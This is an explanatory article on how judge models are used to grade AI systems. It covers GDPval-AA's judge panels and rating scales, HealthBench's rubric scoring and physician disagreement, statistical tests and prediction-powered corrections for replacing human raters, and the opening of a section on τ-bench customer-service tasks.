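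It cannot remove a preference for one model's style if the judges share it. Artificial Analysis estimates η from past GDPval-AA judgments made by judge models, so a judge with a high η fits the pattern of those judgments but may still disagree with professionals. On its methodology page, Artificial Analysis describes a self-preference check for the panel that grades a legal benchmark, but no such check for GDPval-AA and no comparison of the GDPval-AA panel with human experts.

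The judges and the scale changed repeatedly in 2026. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the original version, in which Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge.

| Change in 2026 | Judges | Fixed point of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| First version, January | Gemini 3 Pro, later Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | An earlier baseline |
| Version 2, June | Panel of three models | Human experts' work at 1000 |
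| New panel, September | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Human experts' work at 1000 |
| Version 2.1, September | Same panel | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) at 1600 |

Google's withdrawal of Gemini 3 Pro forced the first change of judge. Version 2 changed the judges, the software environment, the turn limit and the scale together, so a change in a model's rating between the two versions can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Artificial Analysis says the ratings shifted in version 2.1 but the order of the models stayed largely the same. In October it removed GDPval-AA from its main index of model intelligence, though it still publishes the ratings separately.

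### Why the two kinds of score are not comparable

OpenAI's expert win rates compare a model's work with a professional's, while GDPval-AA's ratings use the same tasks but compare models only with each other. A win rate of 50% with ties counted as wins means that experts judged the model's work at least as good as a professional's half the time. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points. On the usual Elo scale, its lead of 266 points over the DeepSeek model implies it should win about 82% of their comparisons. These ratings would be the same whether all the listed models were better than human professionals or all were worse.

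Version 2 did include human work as a reference point, with its rating fixed at 1000, so a model that beat it in 74% of comparisons would be rated about 1180. But a win rate calculated from these ratings would still reflect the preferences of judge models, not experts, and the two tests treat ties differently. OpenAI's leaderboard gives GPT-5 at low effort 31.9% for wins alone and 34.6% for wins and ties together. Counting ties as half-wins, as GDPval-AA does, gives about 33%.

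The models also work under different conditions in the two tests. OpenAI tested Claude through its ordinary user interface so it could use its best tools for creating files, whereas Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same environment. Using the same environment is fairer for comparing models, but a model's score could differ between the two tests even with identical graders.

OpenAI still used the expert method in its 2026 conference poster for *GDPval*, where the best model won or tied in about 74% of comparisons with industry experts' work. For recent models from Anthropic and DeepSeek, LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA* lists ratings from Artificial Analysis, including 1633 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1554 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max. Both the percentages and the ratings may appear under the name GDPval, so readers have to check which test produced a figure.

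A rating also needs a version number. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of 1633 dates from the first half of 2026, and Artificial Analysis rates Claude Opus 5 at 1730 on the version 2.1 scale. The 97-point difference does not measure progress, because the two ratings have different fixed points and come from different judges.

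## HealthBench and the limit that physicians' disagreement sets

In GDPval, experts judge which of two finished pieces of work is better, and they often disagree. HealthBench, a medical-advice test that OpenAI released in 2025, breaks the judgment into smaller questions. Physicians write a list of criteria (a *rubric*) for each conversation, and a judge model decides whether the system's answer meets each one. Every system receives the same user messages, so the judge model replaces only the rater. But physicians also disagree about individual criteria, which limits how closely any judge can be shown to match them.

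### How rubric grading works

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and describe its scoring rule. Each criterion carries points, positive for something a good answer does and negative for an error or a danger. The judge model reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion with its points, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. The score for a conversation is

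score = total points of the criteria met / total of all positive points

Suppose a user writes that his father has crushing chest pain, and two systems answer.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +9 | met | met |
| Advises against driving to hospital | +6 | met | not met |
| Explains what to do until help arrives | +5 | not met | met |
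| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | not met | met |
| Score | | 15/20 = 0.75 | 6/20 = 0.30 |

For the last criterion, "met" means that the answer contains the fault, not that the answer is good. HealthBench's prompt includes two examples to make this clear to the judge. If the judge wrongly marked this criterion as met for answer A, the score would fall from 0.75 to 0.35.

An answer that met only the last criterion would score −0.40. HealthBench averages the scores of all conversations before limiting the result to between 0 and 1, so a harmful answer lowers the average. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but raises each negative score to zero before averaging. The two rules can therefore give different overall scores for the same answers and verdicts.

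### GPT-4.1 compared with physicians

To check HealthBench's judge model, GPT-4.1, physicians judged whether existing answers met individual criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes, such as emergency referrals.

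When two raters mark the same share of criteria as met, macro F1 equals (1 + κ)/2, where κ is Cohen's kappa. Chance-level agreement therefore gives a macro F1 of 0.5 rather than 0, and GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which implies a macro F1 of about 0.68 between two physicians. By this estimate, GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician about as well as another physician would.

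The check covers only 34 criteria, each used in many conversations. It provides less evidence about the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, which also count towards HealthBench's scores.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas wanted to know whether the disagreement came from strict and lenient physicians, from vague criteria or from something else. They fitted a linear mixed model to the verdicts, coded 1 for met and 0 for not met:

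verdict = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

Differences in how lenient physicians are in general (the physician effect) accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences in how easy criteria are to meet (the criterion effect) accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was variation from case to case.

Only part of the 81.8% of variance in the residual comes from disagreement. The model has no term for the answer being graded, so the residual also contains differences between answers that physicians agree on, as when one plainly meets a criterion and another plainly does not. The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate the two. If two physicians differ on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. On this estimate, case-specific disagreement makes up about 60% of the variance, and agreed differences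 between answers about 22%. General leniency still matters very little. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

A second analysis modelled the physicians' disagreement. The criterion they were marking explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the measure. Disagreement did not differ significantly between any two of 26 medical specialties. A model that used features such as answer length identified contested cases only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance), and models that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

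The clearest predictor of disagreement between physicians was missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, HealthBench includes labels for the kind of uncertainty in the conversation, which physicians decided as a group in a separate step.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only irreducible (medicine has no settled answer) | 2,376 | 13.4% |
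| Some reducible (missing context or ambiguous wording) | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that most disagreement would remain even if the conversations were better written. They are probably right, but the 3% figure understates the possible gain. If filling the gaps brought the third group down to 13.2%, disagreement across these cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, or by nearly a third. This assumes that the missing information causes the extra disagreement, but the contested conversations may differ in other ways.

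### How disagreement caps measured agreement

Suppose a share q of all physicians would mark a case as met. Two physicians picked at random then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Even the best possible judge, which always gives the majority's answer, disagrees with a randomly chosen physician whenever that physician is in the minority.

How high the cap is depends on how opinion divides. A disagreement rate of 22.5% could arise in either of these ways:

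- Physicians split about 87 to 13 on every case. The best possible judge would then agree with a physician 87% of the time, well above the 77.5% agreement between two physicians.
- Physicians are unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly split on the other 45%. No judge could then agree with a physician more than 77.5% of the time.

Every other division of opinion with the same disagreement rate puts the cap between 77.5% and 87%. HealthBench's data cannot narrow this range much, because 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, and two graders can split one to one whether the wider profession is divided evenly or 87 to 13.

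A judge model can do better than a second physician if it makes fewer random errors, so agreement between physicians is not always an upper limit for the judge. Yan and colleagues, however, call their physicians' macro F1 of 0.89 the theoretical upper bound for their grader.

### Two readings of the cap

The HealthBench result can be read as showing that GPT-4.1 is as good a rater as a physician. Borgohain and Mariathas lean toward this reading, and attribute GPT-4.1's modest F1 of 0.709 more to disagreement among physicians than to a limitation of the model. On this evidence, a clinic that would accept a second physician's verdicts has no obvious reason to reject GPT-4.1's.

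The opposing view is that a single correct label, usually the majority's, hides legitimate differences between physicians, so agreement with it doesn't show that a judge or a physician grades well. HealthBench lists differences in risk tolerance and communication style among the causes of disagreement. A physician with a low tolerance for risk, for example, may want every patient with a headache to hear about warning signs, and that preference is not a random error.

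A judge could consistently take one side and still agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other. Suppose physicians split evenly on 45% of cases and agree on the rest, and the judge always sides with the stricter half. It would agree with a randomly chosen physician 77.5% of the time, but it would mark only 54.5% of criteria as met, compared with 77% for physicians. Its macro F1 would be about 0.75, higher than the 0.68 between physicians, because macro F1 gives the rarer "not met" label equal weight and the judge marks "not met" whenever a physician does.

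Real judge models show a similar pattern. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, compared GPT-5.1 with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts. GPT-5.1's macro F1 against the physicians averaged 0.759, close to the 0.772 between the two groups. But GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Replacing either group with GPT-5.1 would therefore lower the average score by at least 14 points, even though agreement would barely change. Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose the stricter judge to get a conservative estimate.

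Whether the disagreement is legitimate depends partly on whether physicians would give the same verdict if they graded a case again. If they often change their minds, many splits are noise, and a majority label removes some of it. If they hold to their verdicts, the majority label discards a real minority view. The HealthBench data can't show which is true, because no physician graded the same case twice. In a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy again repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time, which suggests that noise could be a large part of the disagreement. Irreducible medical uncertainty also does not raise disagreement, which makes it less likely that most splits are reasonable differences over medicine, though they could still be differences over tone, caution or how to read a criterion.

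### Rules for accepting a judge model

Later medical benchmarks set explicit rules for accepting a judge, but they differ in what they compare the judge with. For *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians marked whether an existing answer met each criterion, and a review group settled their disagreements. Hisada and colleagues tested nine judge configurations against the 997 settled labels. The best, Qwen3.8-27B without a reasoning step, reached a macro F1 (which they call balanced F1) of 0.851. The macro F1 between the two physicians was 0.756.

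To pass, a judge had to be *non-inferior* to the best candidate judge, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them lay entirely above −0.03. Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting passed, with a difference of −0.005 and an interval from −0.026 to 0.016. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.795 and failed, even though it was above the physicians' figure, which was only a reference line. Among the judges that passed, the team preferred one it could run itself, and then the cheapest.

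Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, compared their judge with individual reviewers instead. Three senior physicians marked 1,296 criteria on answers from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The judge was acceptable if it met either of two conditions:

- its macro F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the reviewers' values
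- its 95% confidence interval included the reviewers' average.

It scored 0.930, with an interval from 0.915 to 0.945, and the reviewers averaged 0.904, so it passed.

The two rules treat small samples in opposite ways. Under the Japanese rule, with half as many cases, Gemini's interval would have widened to about −0.035 at the lower end, and Gemini would have failed. Under the rule that Zhao and colleagues used, a wider interval is more likely to include the reviewers' average, so a weak judge can pass because the researchers collected too little data. But the Japanese rule compares judges with one another, so the best candidate would pass even if all of them were poor. A non-inferiority margin against the physicians would avoid both problems. The alternative annotator test, a formal test of replacement, comes close to this.

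What counts as the correct label also affects the result.

| Benchmark | Macro F1, physicians | Macro F1, judge model | Judge compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.57–0.73 by theme | 0.709 | Individual physicians |
| Hisada and colleagues | 0.756 | 0.851 | Settled label from two physicians and a review |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.904 | 0.930 | Majority of three physicians |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.772 | 0.759 | Each of two physician groups |
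| Yan and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.76 | Two physicians |

The judge clearly beat the physicians only where researchers compared it with a label that several people had settled, which is less noisy than one physician's verdict. In the Japanese data, the two physicians agreed with the settled labels at 0.858 and 0.898, slightly better than the best judge, but their scores are inflated because their own verdicts went into the labels. In a fairer comparison, on 52 conversations for which HealthBench's original physician verdicts were available, judge models working in English agreed with individual physicians at 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians agreed with each other at 0.728.

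The table also shows why a fixed pass mark would not work. A macro F1 of 0.76 is level with the physicians in the Japanese benchmark but far below them in *LiveMedBench*, although Yan and colleagues describe their grader as an effective proxy for human judgment. Physicians' agreement varies even within a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues found that physicians agreed at 0.837 on answers from DeepSeek V3.2 but only 0.706 on answers from Kimi K2.5. A check on a single system's answers, like the one by Zhao and colleagues, may therefore not hold for other systems.

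The overall figure also hides the results on critical errors, which matter most because a single one wipes out all of an answer's points. The judge scored 0.906 on this type of criterion and the reviewers averaged 0.930, though that gap is within the margin of error. The judge did at least as well as the reviewers on every other type.

### What separate criteria gain and leave out

Splitting a judgment into criteria should make scores more reliable, because random mistakes on a dozen small verdicts partly cancel. There is little direct evidence for this. In *LiveMedBench*, scores built from criteria correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a judge model that gave one overall score. But the test had only 50 cases, and the physicians had also graded by criteria, which favours the criteria-based scores.

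Criteria make it possible to see which part of a score is wrong. Hisada and colleagues graded identical answers with a plain translation of HealthBench's criteria and with their Japanese version. Verdicts changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded unchanged criteria again. In one chest-pain conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 with the translated criteria, which asked for Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 with the Japanese criteria. An agreement check would not reveal this mistake, because two graders could agree that the answer omits the Brazilian numbers. The ranking of 18 models would not reveal it either, because it stayed much the same (a Kendall's tau of 0.82).

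An invented drug interaction does not lower the score if no criterion covers it. Longer answers also have more chances to meet criteria. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for shorter or more detailed answers, scores rose by about 0.058 per 1,000 characters, though some of the extra text may have been useful. Physicians' own answers also fall short of a full score. In *ClinConsensus*, they met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average.

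Disagreement can also enter through the rubric. In one HealthBench conversation, a breastfeeding mother who takes the antidepressant sertraline asks how to time her dose to feel less groggy. The rubric, which combines several physicians' criteria, gives 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose when tiredness builds up. It deducts 10 for recommending such a change without first telling her to consult her psychiatrist. A single sentence in an answer can meet both criteria, for a net loss of three points. The Japanese reviewers resolved the conflict by turning the 7 points into a 10-point penalty. Comparing a judge with physicians would not have revealed the conflict, because they could all agree that the answer met both criteria.

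## Statistical tests of whether a judge model may replace raters

Each medical benchmark made up its own rule for accepting a judge model, but researchers have proposed general procedures that anyone with several raters can apply. Some give a yes-or-no answer on whether a judge model is an adequate substitute for one more human rater. Another approach uses the judge model without making this decision, measures its average error on a small human-labelled sample, and subtracts that error from the score.

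### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether a model represents the rest of a rating panel about as well as a member of the panel does:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, measure how closely that rater's label and the model's label match the labels of the remaining raters. For categories, closeness is the share of remaining raters who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it depends on the root mean squared distance from their scores.
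2. Compute ρᶠ, the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the left-out rater, and ρʰ, the share on which the rater is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the human rater's greater cost. The test statistic is t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n). For each of the n items, d is 1 if the rater is closer, −1 if the model is closer and 0 for a tie, d̄ is the average of these values and s is their standard deviation. A strongly negative t favours the model.
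4. Repeat this for every rater, then correct the p-values for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. It limits the expected share of false wins among the model's wins to 5%, even though the tests depend on each other.
5. Compute the *winning rate*, the share of raters that the model beats. The model passes if this is at least one half.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. This allowance lets a model "beat" a rater even when it matches the rest of the panel less closely than the rater does.

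For example, suppose three physicians mark 100 answers as pass or fail. They all agree on 88, and each physician disagrees with the other two on four of the remaining 12. A judge model gives the same mark as the majority on all but 14 answers, which it passes and all three physicians fail. Whichever physician the test leaves out, that physician is closer to the other two on those 14 answers, the model is closer on the four where the physician disagreed with them, and the other 82 are ties. The average d is (14 − 4)/100 = 0.10. With ε at 0.2, t is −2.4 and p is about 0.009 for each physician, which is still significant after the correction.

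The model beats all three physicians and passes the test, even though its pass rate is 14 points above the majority's. It agrees with each physician on 82% of answers, while any two physicians agree on 92%. If ε were 0.15, the model would fail (p ≈ 0.12).

The choice of ε mattered about as much in real data. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models and found that nearly all passed on nearly every data set when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They accept any value that researchers can justify, and list the consequences of wrong labels as one possible reason. But their rule of thumb is most lenient when the model replaces experts, and evaluators often hire experts because mistakes would have serious consequences.

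The test needs at least three raters who label the same items. With only two, it shows which rater the model resembles more. Each rater should label at least 30 items. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough when ε was 0.2, while an ε of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

### Results on ten data sets

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten data sets. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The table gives winning rates for two of the models with a plain prompt without examples.

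| Task | Raters | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 90% | 90% |
| Framing of climate news | 4 skilled | 100% | 100% |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 skilled | 0% | 100% |
| Emotional support in chatbot replies | 4 experts | 75% | 0% |
| Comparison of chat answers (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0% | 0% |
| Quality of machine-written summaries | 3 experts | 0% | 0% |

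The models did worst on the last three tasks, in which people rated the output of AI systems, despite the larger allowance for experts. Some failures may come from too little data. The MT-Bench items had only about two ratings each, so leaving out one rater usually left a single person's verdict as the standard. A failed test means the data did not show the model to be good enough, which is weaker than showing that it is worse than a person.

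A model can also pass overall while failing on part of the task. On the skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on colour features, but they struggled with shape, such as whether a border was irregular. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend testing each aspect and each domain separately.

The test can also favor a poor judge when most labels are the same. When experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, was at least as close to the panel as the left-out expert on 87% of items, compared with about 45% for the other models. But across all four aspects of the summaries, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. A judge that gave every summary the top score would do well on this measure but never identify an inconsistent one.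 Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

### AltRA-Test

Many data sets cannot meet the requirement for a shared group of raters. In crowdsourcing, one person may label five items and leave, and some published data sets do not identify the raters at all. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a successor that needs only three or more human labels per item, whoever gave them. It works by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples from the data to see how much a result varies:

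1. Draw items at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the data set. For each item, draw three of its human labels. These form an all-human panel.
2. Replace one of the three labels for each item, chosen at random, with the model's label. This gives a mixed panel.
3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel (Rₕ) and for the mixed panel (Rₘ).
4. Compute Rₘ − Rₕ + c(1 − Rₕ), where c is 0.1 by default.
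5. Repeat several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The term c(1 − Rₕ) is the margin. The default lets the model increase the panel's disagreement by up to a tenth, so an all-human alpha of 0.60 may fall to 0.56, and one of 0.90 only to 0.89. (Panels of more than three get a smaller margin, because one label then has less effect.)

The model in the physician example would fail this test. Adding it to the panel raises the rate of disagreement between two members from 8% to almost 15%, far more than the margin allows.

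In simulations with known correct labels, AltRA-Test accepted more of the models that outperformed the human raters than the older test did, while accepting worse models at the same rate. It accepted 88% of the better models with 100 items and 98% with 200, while accepting fewer than 5% of the worse ones. Three of the paper's authors also designed the older test, so an independent comparison would be useful. A similar check was possible on one real data set, whose images have known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person passed AltRA-Test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

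Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. When prompted to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and data set. Passing depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed at assigning star ratings to restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how persuasive a text is or how lonely its writer seems. Models that passed with 300 items needed a median of 111 items to pass.

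Letting each model use its best prompt raised the number of passes to 95. This figure is probably somewhat too high, since a model with up to five attempts has more chances to pass by luck. An evaluator who chooses a prompt this way should run the final test on fresh items.

Passing the test means little when human raters hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that labelled items at random began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1, because the margin grows with disagreement. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. The kinds of judgment that evaluators would most like to automate often fall short of this. Alpha was below 0.2 in most of their data sets in which people chose between generated outputs, and it was 0.01 for synthetic voices.

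A judge model that passes on average over the whole pool can also fail within a smaller group of raters. In a data set on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with the full pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. With 13 tests per model, a few failures could be due to chance, but the other three models all failed in the same group, Latinx raters.

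Neither test directly measures whether a model is too lenient or too strict. A judge that is consistently stricter than people, as GPT-5.1 was in ClinConsensus, might pass a test based on agreement and still produce scores that can't be compared with earlier scores from human raters.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

The other approach accepts that the judge is biased and estimates the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any field where a machine can make cheap predictions of expensive measurements, such as protein structures. For an average score, the estimate is

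corrected score = (judge's average on N items) − (judge's average − people's average on n other items)

N is large and n is small. The second bracket estimates how far the judge is from people on average. The estimate has a variance of

σ²(judge − human)/n + σ²(judge)/N

where the first σ² is the variance of the difference between the judge's score and the human score for the same item, and the second is the variance of the judge's scores.

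Suppose a judge model passes 72% of a system's answers to 10,000 questions. An evaluator draws another 200 answers at random and has both people and the judge label them. The judge passes 74% and people pass 68%. The judge alone passes 10% of the answers and people alone pass 4%, so they disagree on 14%. The judge is six points too lenient, so the corrected pass rate is 72 − 6 = 66%.

The difference between the two labels is +1 on 10% of items, −1 on 4% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 0.137. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.202. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.137/200 + 0.202/10,000 ≈ 0.00071, which gives a standard error of about 2.7 points.

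| Estimate | Pass rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 72% | 0.4 points | 71–73% |
| People alone, 200 answers | 68% | 3.3 points | 62–74% |
| Judge corrected by people | 66% | 2.7 points | 61–71% |

The confidence interval computed from the judge's scores alone is narrow, but it does not account for the judge's bias. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the 200 human labels, so having the judge score a million answers would barely reduce it.

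A corrected score is also on the human scale, so it can continue an older series of human ratings if the raters still apply the old standard. Trend scoring can check whether they do. The scores from a model that has passed a replacement test are still on the model's own scale.

If the judge is poor, subtracting a noisy estimate of its error may add more uncertainty than the extra items remove. A tuned version of the correction therefore takes a weighted average of the corrected score and the plain human average. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains that, with the right weight, the interval in large samples is never wider than the one from human labels alone. In the example, the best weight on the corrected score is about 0.7, which gives a pass rate of 66.6% and a standard error of 2.5 points.

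Human labels on a random sample of answers measure the judge's error even if nobody has noticed its cause, such as a preference for length. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a made-up student project that compares ordinary answers with answers in plain language. The judge gives longer answers higher scores, and the plain-language answers are shorter, so the scores wrongly suggest that plain language did not help.

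Recent work extends prediction-powered inference to other kinds of scores. Search researchers, for example, label single documents but compute a score for each query, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to that mismatch. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning, which also uses expert labels to correct a model's labels. On average over four data sets, both methods came closer to a reference result than a small expert sample alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its performance varied more between data sets.

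### The limit on label savings

How many human labels a judge can save depends on ρ, here the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, measure the saving by an *efficiency factor*, the number by which an evaluator would have to multiply the human labels to get the same precision without the judge. Its upper limit is

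1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the worked example, ρ² is about 0.45, so the limit is 1.8. With 10,000 judged answers, the tuned correction gets close to that limit, and the 200 human labels give about the same precision as 356 human labels alone.

Their main theorem states that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the factor cannot exceed two, however many items the judge scores. At best, the judge saves half the human labels. The theorem applies under these conditions:

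- Each item has a true score of either 0 or 1, such as wrong or right, and the judge's score is also 0 or 1. (A slightly weaker result holds if the judge gives graded scores.)
- The evaluator has true scores for a random sample of items.
- The correction method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average.
- The judge performs no better at the task than the model being evaluated.

A small example shows where the limit comes from. A model answers 100 two-option questions and gets 90 right. The judge answers the same questions, also gets 90 right, and marks the model wrong wherever their answers differ. In the best case, they never make the same mistake, so the judge marks 20 answers wrong, ten correctly and ten because of its own mistakes. ρ² is then 0.44 and the factor is at most 1.8. If both were more accurate, the factor would approach two without reaching it, because half of the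 answers the judge marked wrong would still be right. Models often share mistakes, and if the judge shares five of the model's ten, the limit drops to about 1.25, a saving of only a fifth.

The last condition is hard to avoid when a developer is testing the strongest model available, because there is no stronger model to use as a judge. In experiments on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found factors above two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

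The theorem's condition is less likely to hold where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A judge with a physician's rubric or a reference answer may recognise errors it would have made itself. In the worked example, the judge's verdicts match people's on 86% of answers while the system passes only 68%, so the theorem does not apply, though the saving is still less than half. Even a modest saving can be worthwhile, since reducing expert hours on GDPval by a factor of 1.25 would save about 400 of the roughly 2,000 hours per model.

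Dorner and colleagues also show why high agreement cannot replace the correction. If a judge agrees with the true scores on a share r of items, its average can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. The errors for two models may go in opposite directions, so agreement alone guarantees their order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement, that is 20 points. Leading models often differ by one or two points, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%.

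The judge can even reverse the order of the models. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 two-option questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 plus ten more. Whenever a model is wrong, the judge has made the same mistake and marks the answer right, but it marks the extra correct answers wrong. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B 90, although B is better. Soboroff described this ceiling for search engines.

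### What each method assumes about the human labels

All three methods treat people's labels as the standard, but they use them differently.

| Method | Human labels needed | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test | At least three raters on the same 50–100 items | What the other raters said about each item |
| AltRA-Test | At least three labels on each of about 100 items, from any raters | The agreement that the raters share |
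| Prediction-powered inference | One label per item on a random sample | The human label itself |

Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with the human raters, and the correction will leave that error in the score.

Careless raters make the alternative annotator test easier for a judge model to pass, so an evaluator could get a model approved by hiring a weak panel. Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how well the raters agreed, and using a smaller ε and more items when agreement is low. Prediction-powered inference reproduces the raters' errors. If the true pass rate is 90% and raters mislabel a tenth of the answers at random, they will pass about 82%, and the corrected score will also be close to 82%. Evaluators can't detect these errors from a single label per item, so some items should have two.

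The simple correction formula requires a random sample of items. An evaluator who has people check only difficult or disputed items, where the judge is probably wrong more often, may overcorrect. If the judge were 15 points too lenient on those items but six points too lenient overall, the evaluator would subtract nine points too many. Other sampling methods deliberately choose informative items and adjust for that choice. The judge must also be developed without the labels used to correct it, so an evaluator who adjusted its prompt until it matched 200 human labels needs new labels to measure its error.

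### New systems and new judge versions

Both kinds of result describe one judge on one population of answers, and a new system changes that population. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) calls the resulting problem version-dependent judge error, because each release changes the outputs that a frozen judge assesses.

Reusing an old correction can therefore make a system appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the developer in the worked example releases a new version that writes longer answers, and the judge is ten points too lenient on these instead of six. If the developer still subtracts six, the new version's score will be four points too high. Prediction-powered inference avoids this only if people label a fresh sample from every system.

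Comparing systems therefore requires many human labels. With 200 labels for each of two systems, and a standard error of 2.7 points for each score, the difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so a test would usually miss a real improvement of three points. With separate samples, a three-point gap would need about 1,500 labels per system to be even borderline significant. Using the same questions for both systems reduces that number, because some questions are hard for both.

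Each new version of a judge also needs its own test, and a changed prompt makes a new version. When Calderon and colleagues added four example ratings to GPT-4o mini's prompt for judging summaries, its average winning rate rose from 0% to 77%. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so approving GPT-4o mini as a judge would have meant little without specifying the prompt. Comparing the old and new versions on frozen items can show whether their scores differ, but only human labels can show which version is closer to people.

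## Customer service agents tested on simulated customers

The statistical tests and corrections for judge models require people and the model to label the same answers, which is impossible when the model plays the customer. Researchers instead run the test twice, once with simulated customers and once with people. Two studies did this in 2026 with τ-bench, a popular test of customer service *agents*, which are language models that can chat with customers and look up or change a company's records.

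### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, describe 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task runs as follows:

1. A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. Its prompt contains an instruction that the agent never sees, with the customer's identity, request and preferences.
2. The agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools, which are functions that read or change the company's database. It has to ask the customer for anything else it needs.
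3. The two exchange messages until the simulated customer ends the conversation. The customer cannot see what the agent does in the database.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct outcome, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for.

In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent succeeds if it makes only one change to the database, returning the bottle to her credit card, and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score for a conversation is

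reward = (database correct) × (information given)

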